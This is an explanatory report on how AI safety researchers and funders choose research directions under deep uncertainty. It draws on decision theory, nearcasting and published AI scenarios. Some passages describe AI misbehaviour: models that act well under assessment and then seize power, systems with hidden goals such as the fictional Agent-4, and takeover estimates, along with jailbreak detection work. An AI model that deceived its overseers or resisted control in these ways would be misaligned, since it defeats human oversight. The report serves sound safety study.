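# Choosing AI research directions when the future of the technology cannot be predicted

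## The choice and why it is hard

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accidental failure, or the pursuit of unintended goals. Much of it concerns systems that do not exist yet, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that could do most intellectual work about as well as people do. Money and researchers are limited, so someone has to choose among research directions, which are lines of work that take months or years and share a question or a method. This report calls that person a strategist. The strategist may be a funder, the head of a laboratory, or a doctoral student looking for a topic.

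A strategist who chooses a research direction commits years of work to a future state of the technology that nobody can describe with confidence. The results arrive late, and even then the strategist may not be able to tell how much the work helped.

### A team with three years of funding

Suppose a team of five researchers has funding for three years. They could work on current models, for instance by studying how today's large language models (the systems behind chatbots) work internally to find out why they sometimes deceive users. They could do foundational theory, asking what it means mathematically for any agent to have a goal or accept correction, however it is built. Or they could build evaluation tools that test what an AI system can do and how it behaves before a company releases it. Five people cannot do all of this well, and someone hired to prove theorems will not easily switch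 to running experiments in the second year.

Decision theory has a standard way to set out such a problem. As Casey Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, explains, it starts from a table with a row for every available act, a column for every way the relevant contingencies could turn out, and a consequence in every cell. The strategist gives each column a probability and each consequence a value, multiplies, adds along the row, and takes the act with the highest total, its expected utility. Here is a toy version with invented values:

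| | AGI soon, from today's methods | AGI later, from other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Current models | 10 | 1 |
| Foundational theory | 2 | 8 |
| Evaluation tools | 6 | 6 |

If *p* is the probability of the left-hand column, work on current models has an expected score of 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 9*p*. Theory has an expected score of 8 − 6*p*, and evaluation scores 6 in either case. Theory scores highest when *p* is below one third, current models when it is above five ninths, and evaluation in between. Two sensible people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about what the team should do, because someone who put *p* at 0.2 would choose theory and someone who put it at 0.7 would choose current models.

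For a real calculation, the team would need to know much more than *p*. It would need to know which kinds of AI will arrive, and nobody knows whether the methods behind today's language models will lead to AGI. It would also need to know when they will arrive, and informed people still differ by decades. It would need to know what will go wrong, since a model that deceives its developers calls for different research from a model that thieves steal. It would need to know who will use the results, because a test for dangerous abilities helps only if a company or a regulator runs it and acts on what it finds. The team can ask those people what they want today, but they can't tell it who will hold their jobs in three years. Finally, the team would need to know what others would have done anyway. If another group would have published the same tests six months later, the team's work only gives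 the world those tests six months sooner, and the 6 in the bottom row is far too high.

*Optimizing AI Safety Research*, a Future of Life Institute interview with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, describes an attempt at part of this calculation. His colleague Max Dalton tried to model mathematically how extra money and people turn into progress on a safety problem. The model suited technical projects with clear feedback best. Strategic and ethical work, which might matter as much, was harder to quantify.

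### Fifteen open questions

Cotton-Barratt, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also listed what a strategist does not know. *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* (2017) sets out fifteen questions under four headings. On timelines, he asked when AGI will come, how fast or discontinuous progress towards it will be, and how explosive an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving AI) could become. On the development setting, he asked how many major groups there will be, whether industry, government or academia will develop AGI, whether there will be arms races, how open development will be, and how far laboratory systems will be ahead of those in use. On the technology, he asked what the first AGI will be based on, how transparent early systems will be, whether AI will change the strategic situation before AGI arrives, and how far systems will remain tools.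 On safety work, he asked what is most likely to cause a catastrophe, how much safety research there will be, and which problems it will cover.

Even if every question had only two possible answers, there would be 32,768 combinations. The team's table would need that many columns.

A few of the questions have narrowed since 2017. Private companies now build the most capable systems, and they build them on large neural networks. The Future of Life Institute's interview included a warning that researchers might spend years making such networks safe and transparent, only for AGI to arrive on some other architecture. So far, no other architecture has replaced them. The systems have also become less like tools, since companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instruction. The timing of AGI and the most likely cause of a catastrophe are as contested as they were in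 2017.

Cotton-Barratt points out that an unknown nobody is trying to change matters only if its value would affect which work is preferred. Whether AGI is five or fifty years away clearly meets that condition. In the interview's example, researchers with five years left might keep to the most essential work, such as making systems transparent, while with thirty years they could spend more time on theory.

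Cotton-Barratt gives a formula for comparing two such cases, in which the ratio of the value of the work equals the odds ratio times the leverage ratio. Suppose a strategist thinks AGI in fifty years is four times as likely as AGI in five, but that a year of her work would do ten times as much good in the five-year case, because few others would have had time to contribute. Work for the short case is then worth ¼ × 10, or 2.5 times, as much as work for the long one, and she should prepare for the future she thinks less likely. The arithmetic is sound, but the leverage of ten is as much a guess as the odds. Cotton-Barratt gives one reason to expect more leverage in the near term, which he calls nearsightedness. People can see roughly what near-term scenarios look like, whereas work for distant ones may turn out to be confused from the start.

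He also considers a variable a good target for a strategist if people can change it significantly, changing it would significantly affect the chance of a good outcome, and they know which direction of change is good. He counts the amount of well-directed safety work as a good target and timelines as a bad one.

### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

A roulette player does not know where the ball will land, but she knows the odds for each slot. Economists call this risk. In 1921, the American economist Frank Knight distinguished it from uncertainty, in which nobody can calculate the odds. This is now called Knightian uncertainty.

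The team would be in Knight's situation if it trusted everything in its table except *p*. Decision theorists have rules for that. One, called dominance, is to drop any act that never does better than some other act and sometimes does worse, which eliminates nothing in the toy table. Another is to compare acts by their worst consequence. This favours evaluation, whose worst score is 6, against 2 for theory and 1 for current models. Helgeson observes that such rules take the table for granted. To use them, somebody must already have thought of every act worth considering and every contingency that matters, and divided the contingencies finely enough to see how each act turns out. Helgeson calls this work "structuring the decision" and finds that decision theorists offer limited guidance on it.

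Researchers who advise on long-lived problems such as climate adaptation and water supply call the wider difficulty "deep uncertainty". *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from RAND, the American policy research organisation where much of this work began, says it exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the models that relate the main forces in a system, the probabilities of its key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. The DMDU Society, the field's professional association, adds the question of which consequences to consider.

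All of this applies to the team. Researchers disagree about the model, for instance about whether methods that make current AI systems behave well will carry over to far more capable ones. They also disagree about *p*, and about values, such as how much present harm to accept for a lower chance of a later catastrophe. Even if everyone in a laboratory feels certain, the group faces deep uncertainty when its members are certain of different things.

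One can object that a strategist can always write down a probability. Climate researchers have argued about this for years. Some hold that the science cannot support probabilities for future climates, while others reply that if experts decline to give numbers, less informed people will supply their own. This reply has some force for the team, because anyone who accepts the toy table, maximises expected utility and picks theory has in effect put *p* at no more than one third. The reply is weaker when it comes to a column that nobody has thought of. Robert Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, goes further and argues that under deep uncertainty, advice based on predictions can often undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions.

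### Judging a decision and judging a procedure

Herbert Simon, an American economist and cognitive scientist, focused on the person who has to choose. The "economic man" of classical theory knows all his options, foresees the consequences of each, and can calculate which is best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon proposed in 1955 to replace economic man with an agent whose behaviour fits the information and computing power that real organisms have. Simon later named this idea bounded rationality.

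Simon used chess as an example. To find the best move by exact calculation, a player would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Experts seldom look at as many as a hundred branches. They recognise familiar patterns, examine a few promising moves, and stop when one is good enough. Simon called this satisficing, which means going through the options until one meets the chooser's threshold for an acceptable result, known as the aspiration level.

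Satisficing is a heuristic, a simple rule of choice. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, adopt a definition on which a heuristic ignores part of the information in order to decide faster, with less effort, or more accurately. Ignoring information can improve accuracy because a method with many adjustable parts fits accidents in the data as well as the real pattern, and when there are few data the accidents can obscure the pattern. On small data sets, a formula that gives every predictor the same weight often forecasts better than one whose weights a statistician has fitted. Hertwig and colleagues conclude that, other things being equal, the greater the uncertainty, the more likely a simple rule is to match or beat a complex one.

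It is unclear how much this helps a strategist. Much of the evidence comes from tasks in which researchers can score the answers, but it takes years before anyone can score a research direction. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has also argued that simple rules fail where other people respond and compete, as AI companies and governments do. Hertwig and colleagues disagree, arguing that rivals' behaviour adds to the uncertainty and so gives another reason to expect simple rules to work.

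Herbert Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) distinguishes two meanings of "rational". Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the goal under the given conditions, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Finding the cheapest diet that meets fixed nutritional limits at known prices is a problem with a correct answer and a method for reaching it. Finding the shortest route through a great many cities also has a correct answer, but a travelling salesman cannot check every route, so he needs a method that finds good routes with reasonable effort. Choosing a research direction is more like the salesman's problem, except that the researcher also lacks much of the information the salesman starts with.

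The distinction changes how one should judge the team. Suppose it chooses theory, and soon afterwards a company builds AGI from language models. The choice was wrong, but whether the team chose badly depends on what it could have known and how it weighed that information. Simon describes an experiment that illustrates this. Subjects see a random sequence in which 70 per cent of the symbols are X, and try to guess the next one. Someone who always guesses X is right 70 per cent of the time, and the misses are no reason to change the rule. Almost all subjects look for a pattern instead, guess X about as often as it appears, and are right 58 per cent of the time. A funder who saw only one guess would learn almost nothing about the guesser's method. Most funders have a similar problem judging research teams, because they see the outcomes of only a few grants.

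### Working back and working forward

Backchaining means starting from the desired end state and working back to what somebody must do today. For example, a strategist may want regulators to be able to stop the release of a dangerous model. The strategist may reason that regulators will need a test they can defend in court, and that such a test must predict how a model behaves in real use, so the team should first check whether today's test results hold outside the laboratory. Forward chaining means starting from what people can do now and following what it makes possible. For example, a researcher finds a way to read one simple feature inside a small model, tries it on a larger one, and uses each result to choose the next experiment.

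A theory of change sets out the steps by which people expect a piece of work to lead to a good outcome. *Theory of change*, an explanation on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a charity that distributes bednets. People then have nets and use them, so fewer catch malaria and fewer die. The Stanford Impact Labs' *Unlocking Research Potential* recommends that scholars draw up such a chain by asking what would have to happen, or be true, for their research to have its intended effect. Backchaining is the natural way to write a theory of change, but a forward chainer can also write one and revise it as results come in.

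Someone who plans back from a distant goal may settle on one path and miss the others, while someone who only works forward may make steady progress on something nobody turns out to need. Chess players use both approaches. They build a general advantage through the middle of the game and work back from particular checkmates only near the end.

### Five answers and four disputes

People who have thought about the team's problem give five main answers. Some would describe several ways AI might develop and plan backward from each. Others distrust such descriptions and would follow rules based on what they can see now, such as how tractable a project is and how quickly it gives feedback. A third group would favour research that advances safety more than AI capabilities, whichever future arrives. Strategists who borrow from the study of deep uncertainty would divide their work among directions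 that do acceptably in many futures, and agree in advance which events would make them change course. Some philosophers doubt that anyone has grounds to judge whether the total effects of such a choice are better or worse than those of the alternatives, a problem they call cluelessness.

Four disputes divide these camps. The first is how quickly a plan becomes improbable as its author adds conditions that must all hold, which matters most for planning back from scenarios. The second is how well anyone, expert or not, can predict which research will prove useful. The third is whether, and by how much, safety research speeds up the capabilities it is supposed to make safe. The fourth is whether to do a given piece of research now or wait until the systems it concerns exist and more people, or AI systems themselves, can do the work.

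## Planning back from scenarios of how AI develops

Any choice of research direction rests on uncertain assumptions about how AI will develop, and people who plan back from scenarios try to make those assumptions explicit. They describe a possible course of events, find where it goes wrong, and choose research that would have helped at that point.

The best argument for planning from scenarios is that some research takes years and has to start before there is any sign that anyone needs it. For example, two governments may one day want to inspect each other's data centres and lack the equipment to do so. A researcher who follows what works on today's models gets quick feedback about those models, but she can't discover this need by experiment. She can anticipate it only by imagining the situation in which it would arise.

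### From a scenario to a research direction

To plan back from a scenario, a strategist first describes it in enough detail to specify who builds what and roughly when. She follows it until something goes badly wrong. She then asks what would have prevented the failure, and what people would have needed to know or have by then. Finally, she ranks research directions by how much of this each would provide and how likely it is to do so in time.

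*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the AI Futures Project, describes how writing a scenario changed the group's view of what people should work on now. The group, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, was writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has an AI that programs better than any human. The writers saw that neither government could trust such a deal without a way to check the other's compliance, and that much of the technology for this did not exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it.

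The finished scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, appeared in July 2026. It recommends, rather than predicts, that the two governments agree a treaty to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. He adds that he recently recommended grants to organisations working on it, so the scenario had already led to funding advice.

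Writing the steps down also lets critics and strategists examine one premise instead of arguing about the whole future. *AI 2040*, for example, relies on controlling computer chips. It estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. One reader objected that researchers might discover a learning algorithm so efficient that modest hardware would be enough. Others answered that the plan includes measures to slow such discoveries, and that most progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power anyway. If the first reader is right, monitoring chips is much less useful than the scenario suggests.

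### Nearcasting

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a restricted kind of scenario called a nearcast. It assumes that transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, arrives soon, through methods close to today's, in a world otherwise much like the present. He adapted the word from "nowcast", an estimate of who would win an election if it were held today. Some readers disliked the name because nearcasters, unlike nowcasters, have no record of tested forecasts.

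Karnofsky saw the nearcast as a starting point. Once strategists know what they would do if transformative AI were about to arrive, they can ask how a later world would differ and how that would change their plans. He also thought early arrival deserved special attention, because the nearcast's assumptions are most likely to hold in that case and people will have the least time to think. Cotton-Barratt's formula can favour the less likely future for the same reason. Strategists can also repeat the exercise every few years to see whether they still reach the same recommendations. Karnofsky considered this weak feedback, but there is hardly any other kind in his field.

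His own nearcast is about an invented company called Magma, which has good reason to believe it could, within about a year, build an AI that can automate scientific research. Magma trains its systems by having people approve or disapprove of what they do on a wide range of tasks. Nobody understands much of what goes on inside these systems. Magma can hold a system back for six months to two years for safety reasons without a rival releasing a similar, less safe one in the meantime.

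Karnofsky expected reality to differ, above all because the nearcast implies a more sudden transition than he thought likely. He saw the difficulty as judging which features of a scenario are too specific to bet on. People can reasonably predict that the world will be warmer in thirty years, although they cannot predict rain three weeks from now. In the Magma scenario, the claim that developers will not fully understand their most capable systems is like the climate forecast, while the claim that the leading company will have a year to spare is more like the weather forecast. A research direction that depends only on the first claim is safer than one that depends on both.

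### A ranking based on Magma

In a 2023 talk, Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, carried the nearcast through to the fourth step. The talk was about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He assumed that another developer's AI might cause a catastrophe if Magma left its own unused, and that Magma's AI might seize power if Magma used it without restraint.

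Shlegeris began with the plan that a company in a hurry would probably follow, which is to train a model on internet text and then on people's ratings of its work. He saw two ways this could end in disaster. The raters might approve of harmful actions because they lacked information about the consequences that the model had. Or the model might behave well while people were assessing it, then turn against its makers once it had power. The obvious fixes are to give the raters AI assistants, and to stage fake opportunities for a takeover and watch what the model does.

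He then asked how technical research done now could improve on what a sensible company would do anyway, and sorted projects by the reason for expecting them to help:

| Kind of research | Reason to expect it to help | Example from the talk |
|---|---|---|
| Ready to go | It already works, and a company would use it tomorrow | Training AI systems to point out faults in other systems' answers |
| Worst-case | It would work whatever the facts about future AI turn out to be | Theory at the Alignment Research Center |
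| Gain of function | It produces failures like the feared ones, which others can then study | Tests that try to draw out dangerous behaviour |
| Low-hanging fruit | It is cheap and looks relevant | A student's search for signs of what a model takes to be true |
| Big if true | It would help enormously if it worked | Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model |

The ranking was meant to change over time. Shlegeris expected quick, unprincipled ideas to become more valuable once gain-of-function research had produced realistic failures, because researchers could then try the ideas on those failures and keep whatever worked. He expected that worst-case theory and interpretability would not have enough time to produce results. Both judgements depend on the nearcast's short deadline.

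Shlegeris acknowledged that he could show little benefit from the method. He guessed that his research of the previous year might have been twice as good as it would have been with almost no thought about AGI. But he also believed that the results would probably have been about as useful if he had just been curious about what happens inside neural networks and done good science. This is weak evidence because it is one researcher's estimate of his own work, but it comes from someone who had good reason to believe that the planning had helped.

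He also came to regret the talk's tone. He put the chance of an AI takeover under such a plan at 10 to 20 per cent and called that unacceptable. The choice of scenario had determined which remedies he looked for. He had assumed that Magma would act sensibly and that his own contribution would be technical, so he left out efforts to make companies more careful or to slow them down. He later thought such efforts might reduce the risk to about 1 per cent.

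### Using several scenarios

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) worked from a family of scenarios in which AI leads to human extinction within a century. Their central idea is "prepotent" AI, which would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and which people could not stop once it was deployed. Such a system need not be as intelligent as a human in every respect.

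"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" describes five ways someone might deploy a prepotent AI with the wrong goals, where "prepotent" means that the AI would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop it. Developers might fail to coordinate, fail to notice how powerful the system is, or fail to notice that its goals are wrong. They might lose control of the decision to deploy it, or somebody might deploy it deliberately. Four social conditions would make these events more likely: a race between developers, the economic displacement of people, people's growing dependence on machines, and a breakdown in public discussion of the risk.

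Critch and Krueger examine 29 existing research directions. For each, they give a scenario that shows why the work might matter, examples of research to build on, and the harm the work could do. For instance, the fear that developers will overlook wrong goals is a reason to work on making AI systems transparent. They sort the directions by whether one person or many give the instructions, whether one AI system or many carry them out, and whether the research helps people understand, instruct or control those systems.

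Critch and Krueger do not rank the 29 directions, and they say that their scenarios show what might happen and should be avoided, not what will happen. A doctoral student can find many reasonable topics among the directions, but a funder with money for only three would still have to decide which scenarios deserve the most weight. The entries on side effects make that decision harder, because Critch and Krueger say that excluding every direction with possible harms would have left almost none.

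Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, took a similar approach to policy in 2025. Their paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes four scenarios. In the one they favour, governments build the means to stop dangerous AI development and later use them. In the others, the United States runs a national project to get ahead of everyone else, governments regulate as lightly as they do now, or rival states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. For each scenario, they list the questions researchers would need to answer. A question that matters in several scenarios is more useful to answer than it would seem from any one of them. For example, inspectors would have to detect secret training runs to enforce a halt, and a state would have to detect a rival's secret training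 run before it could threaten to sabotage it.

*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* describes Barnett and Scher's work as the broadest published plan, and calls for more plans that would still work if two out of three conditions failed. Google's safety plan has a little of this breadth. Its first line of defence is to keep a model from pursuing the wrong goals, and its second is to limit the harm if the first fails.

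Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, sorted plans by political will. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes the two ends of his scale. In Plan D, roughly today's world, perhaps ten people inside each company try to put safety measures in place. In Plan A, countries enforce a strong international agreement and slow AI development. Greenblatt tentatively estimates the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent under Plan D and about 7 per cent under Plan A.

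A strategist can use this scale to ask who would use her results. Ten people with little influence need finished methods that take little time and few resources. An international agency with years to spare could use slow research and would need ways to detect cheating. The estimates give weaker support to the view that political will matters more than research, because they compare two worlds without showing that anyone could move from one to the other with a given amount of effort. Some of the fall in risk also comes from having time to apply technical safety work, which someone must do first.

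### Milestones in place of a full route

Karnofsky's later *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* recommends alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects that succeed commercially, and information security. He thought that working on these four was about as much of a plan as anyone needed for the time being, and he did not end up with a detailed plan for getting from the Magma scenario to safety.

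The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives this kind of partial planning a structure in his series of essays *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He separates the "problem profile", the technical facts that determine how hard alignment is, from the "competence profile", the range of problems that civilisation would cope with. Nobody can change the first. The overall chance of avoiding failure is then

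P(success) = Σ P(problem profile) × P(success given that profile),

with the sum taken over all the profiles that might turn out to be real.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that the chance of success is 95 per cent if it is easy and 20 per cent if it is hard. The overall chance of success is then 57.5 per cent. A project that removes the remaining risk in the easy case adds 2.5 points to this, and one that raises the chance of success in the hard case to 30 per cent adds 5. If the problem has only a one-in-five chance of being hard, the first project adds 4 points and the second adds 2. Carlsmith warns for this reason against planning only for the worst case, which might lead researchers to neglect practical measures while they seek a proof of safety. He is equally disturbed by approaches that amount to giving up if the problem turns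 out to be hard.

Carlsmith describes three "security factors" that civilisation can improve. Safety progress lets developers build more capable systems safely, risk evaluation tells them how close they are to danger, and capability restraint keeps them from going further. He compares the situation to exploring a dark cave in which some surfaces carry a slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers need a lamp that melts the slime, a torch to see it by, and the ability to stand still until the lamp has melted it. The evaluation team in the earlier example would be working on the torch, and even an excellent torch will not save explorers who cannot stop.

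Carlsmith then names intermediate milestones, which he calls "waystations". They include a global pause, AI systems that can safely do alignment research, large advances in interpretability, and much better forecasting of risk. Even if nobody has planned the work that follows a waystation, he still expects a planner to explain why reaching it would make that work easier. Some critics of end-to-end plans, such as Lizka Vaintrob, would go further and do without them.

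Raymond Arnold, who works on the forum LessWrong and has had people practise planning on the puzzle game Baba Is You, defends planning. He argues that a plan should connect both to the final problem and to near-term goals that give feedback. Many research proposals do only one of these. The team's theorists may be able to explain how a mathematical account of agency would help with any future AI, but expect no result this year that could show they were wrong. The group working on current models may measure its progress every week but be unable to explain why the measurement would matter for a system that can recognise when it is being tested.

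To meet both halves, the second group could commit to testing, within six months, whether its method for detecting deception works on a model that another team has secretly trained to deceive. It would also have to state what would follow if the method worked, such as a company being able to catch a dangerous model before release, and which part of that claim remains unproven. If the method fails the test, the group loses six months instead of three years.

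### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo's group in April 2025, is a single, highly detailed scenario. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its programming and then its research, and reaches superintelligence over the course of 2027. At the main decision point, its newest system, Agent-4, is speeding up research fiftyfold, the company does not know whether Agent-4 shares its goals, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain has to choose between giving up its lead and continuing with a system it may lose control of.

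Eli Lifland, another of its writers, explained the approach in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The group wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true, but Lifland thought it was valuable to work through a specific hypothesis, even an unlikely one. The story's pace matched Kokotajlo's median forecast at the time the group began writing.

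The story included numerical predictions that its writers could check. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each quantity a pace, which is 1 if it changed as fast as predicted and 0.5 if it changed half as fast. In aggregate, the quantities moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

That average combines very different results. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software faults, rose from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the story's $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the story. The length of programming task that AI could complete grew 1.04 times as fast as in the group's model,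 but 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group first published, which contained an error. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75 per cent, but seven of the fifteen concern computing power, so the graders preferred to average by category.

In a later comment on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, one of the graders explained that the very low grade for AI's contribution to software research came mainly from a lower estimate of the starting point. By then, revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario, and valuations had roughly caught up with it.

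The grade is most useful for setting deadlines. The story's final year began 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, reaching that point would take 32 months, so the final year's events would start at the end of 2027 and finish in mid-2029. The AI Futures Project also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030. A team that began a three-year project in January 2026 would finish a year too late for the original story. On the adjusted dates it would finish during the critical period, so it might still choose the same subject but publish usable results earlier.

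The grade is weak evidence of whether the team has chosen the right subject. Someone who studies how to detect hidden goals because of Agent-4 needs to know whether systems like Agent-4 will have them, and no event in 2025 could have settled that. The graders checked predictions for only the first months of the scenario, and they admit that some were easy. Researchers could not tell from a good grade for 2025 whether AI development would take a different course in 2027.

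The graders' estimate of the leading company's lead is less noticed than the 65 per cent but matters more for research. The story gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, while the graders put the real lead among the top American companies at no more than two months. Magma was free to wait six months or longer. A company two months ahead could wait that long only if its competitors were equally cautious. A strategist who had counted on a comfortable lead should therefore prefer safety methods that a company can apply quickly, or work that makes it easier for competitors to stop together.

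### Scenarios as tests

Critics worry that a vivid scenario makes people neglect other possibilities. Psychologists have found that people judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, and a scenario with named companies and a date for every event is especially easy to imagine. The AI Futures Project agrees that anchoring on one scenario is perhaps the greatest risk of writing one, and that writers can become more confident while still confused about the parts they skipped.

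It replies that a scenario can serve as a test. If a policy's supporters cannot write one plausible story in which it solves the hard part of the problem, that is a serious mark against it. If they can, the policy has only met a minimum requirement. Laws that make AI companies liable for harm do badly in the Agent-4 story, because the threat of a lawsuit would not decide what OpenBrain does with a rival two months behind. They might do well in a story about criminals misusing AI.

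The same test works for research. A strategist writes down the future she expects, then adds the finished research to it. If nothing changes, she looks for a version in which something does and asks how much of the scenario she had to alter. Most projects promise only a small improvement, so failing to prevent a catastrophe is not a serious mark against one. It is a much worse sign if several coincidences must occur before anyone reads the results.

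Judging each strategy across several plausible futures makes the choice depend less on any single one. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends this approach, arguing that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions in this field. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers policymakers five scenarios for this purpose, ranging from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion. The Centre chose them partly because they differ so much from one another.

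The reply holds as long as planners use scenarios to reject ideas or find gaps. *AI 2040* found that the means of verification were missing, for example, and this did not require knowing how likely the treaty was. But to rank current models against theory in the toy table, the team still needs some view of *p*, and its members may well base that view on the story they find easiest to picture.

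## Following local rules instead of a full plan

Dmitry Vaintrob, a former mathematician who writes about interpretability, thinks nobody can yet write a good plan that runs from today's research to a safe outcome with AGI. He was responding to Adam Jones of BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. Jones had spent several weeks looking for plans that covered the whole problem and found hardly any clear ones.

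Vaintrob objects that planners can use only what people already understand. Nobody knows which worrying behaviours will turn out to matter, which will look silly in retrospect, or what guarantees a future theory of AI might offer. Planners therefore build their plans around what is already known, an example of the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where looking is easiest. They also commit to today's concepts, in a field where new ideas spread within months.

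He thinks researchers should, above all, try to understand more before they commit to a direction. He also wants them to collect several rough pictures of how AI might develop and consider how each would affect government and industry. He still thinks planning is useful where present understanding is likely to last, and he accepts that some research is too abstract to help anyone. Raymond Arnold replies that a project should still connect to the final problem, which is compatible with much of this view.

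Vaintrob models this approach on the history of quantum physics. In 1900, Max Planck proposed that energy comes in fixed amounts. For the next 25 years, physicists worked with a patchwork of rules that they admitted made no sense but that roughly matched the experiments. Werner Heisenberg then reached quantum mechanics by reworking a table of numbers from that patchwork. The physicists who built the patchwork made useful progress without knowing what it would lead to.

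### Five rules and what they assume

A strategist who gives up on a full plan still has to choose something. She can use a local rule, which relies on what she can see now. Five are common:

| Local rule | How a strategist applies it | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Importance, neglectedness and tractability | She prefers large problems that few people work on and that more work would help to solve | She can roughly estimate all three, and others have not stayed away for a good reason |
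| Fast feedback | She prefers work that shows within weeks whether it is failing | The quick measure tracks the real goal |
| Informative experiments | She first runs the test most likely to change her mind | She is free to switch to something else |
| Personal fit | She prefers work for which she has unusual skill, data or access | These advantages are large enough to outweigh differences between the problems |
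| Research taste | She follows a trained sense of which questions will lead somewhere | A sense trained on old problems also works on new ones |

Jacob Steinhardt advises starting with the parts of a project likely to reveal failure soonest, which combines the second and third rules.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours writes the first rule as a product of three factors:

good done per extra person = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in work) × (proportional increase in work per extra person)

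The factors measure importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Five more people increase a field of 200 by 2.5 per cent and a field of ten by 50 per cent.

Suppose the team of five with three years of funding is choosing between building better detectors of deception in current models and studying whether people can trust an AI's advice on questions whose answers nobody can check. Say that solving the detector problem completely would be worth 100 units, 200 people work on it, and doubling their number would solve another 10 per cent of it. Solving the advice problem would be worth 60 units, ten people work on it, and doubling their number would solve another 2 per cent. On these invented figures, the team would add about 0.25 units (100 × 0.1 × 5/200) by working on detectors and 0.6 units (60 × 0.02 × 5/10) by working on advice, so by the first rule it should choose advice.

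Under the fast-feedback rule, the team would choose the detector work instead. If it can test a new detector every two weeks but needs eighteen months for a meaningful test of the advice work, then in three years it gets 78 attempts at detectors and two at advice. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of working, the team will almost certainly find at least one useful detector but has only a 19 per cent chance of success with advice.

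The result of the first calculation depends heavily on the 2 per cent. If the true figure is 0.8 per cent, the advice project scores 0.24 and detectors are the better choice under both rules. The team can't estimate this number from past results because nobody has made enough progress on the advice problem. Someone who follows fast feedback doesn't need the estimate, but she ignores the 200 people who might have built the same detectors without her. The team could avoid some of the conflict between the rules by first spending two months looking for a quicker test of the advice project. For example, it could ask a model to advise judges on questions whose answers the team knows but the judges don't.

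### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

A Google DeepMind team that works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers, faced a choice of this kind. It spent much of 2024 on a method called the sparse autoencoder.

As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a list of thousands of numbers. People can seldom tell what any one number means. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, and to rebuild the original list from those entries. They hope that each entry will stand for one concept, such as a question or a threat. They can't check this directly, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. Instead, they had mostly measured how closely the rebuilt list matched the original for a given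 number of entries.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to test the method on a task that mattered even to people with no interest in interpretability. They chose detecting harmful requests from users, including requests disguised with a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get round a model's refusals. They compared the autoencoder with a linear probe, a much simpler detector that multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights to examples they have labelled as harmful or harmless.

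The team expected autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training examples. To test this, they trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, set aside 1,014 similar ones for checking, and collected another 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training prompts. Some of the harmless prompts looked harmful. For example, in some of them the user quoted a dangerous request and asked the model to repeat it in capital letters.

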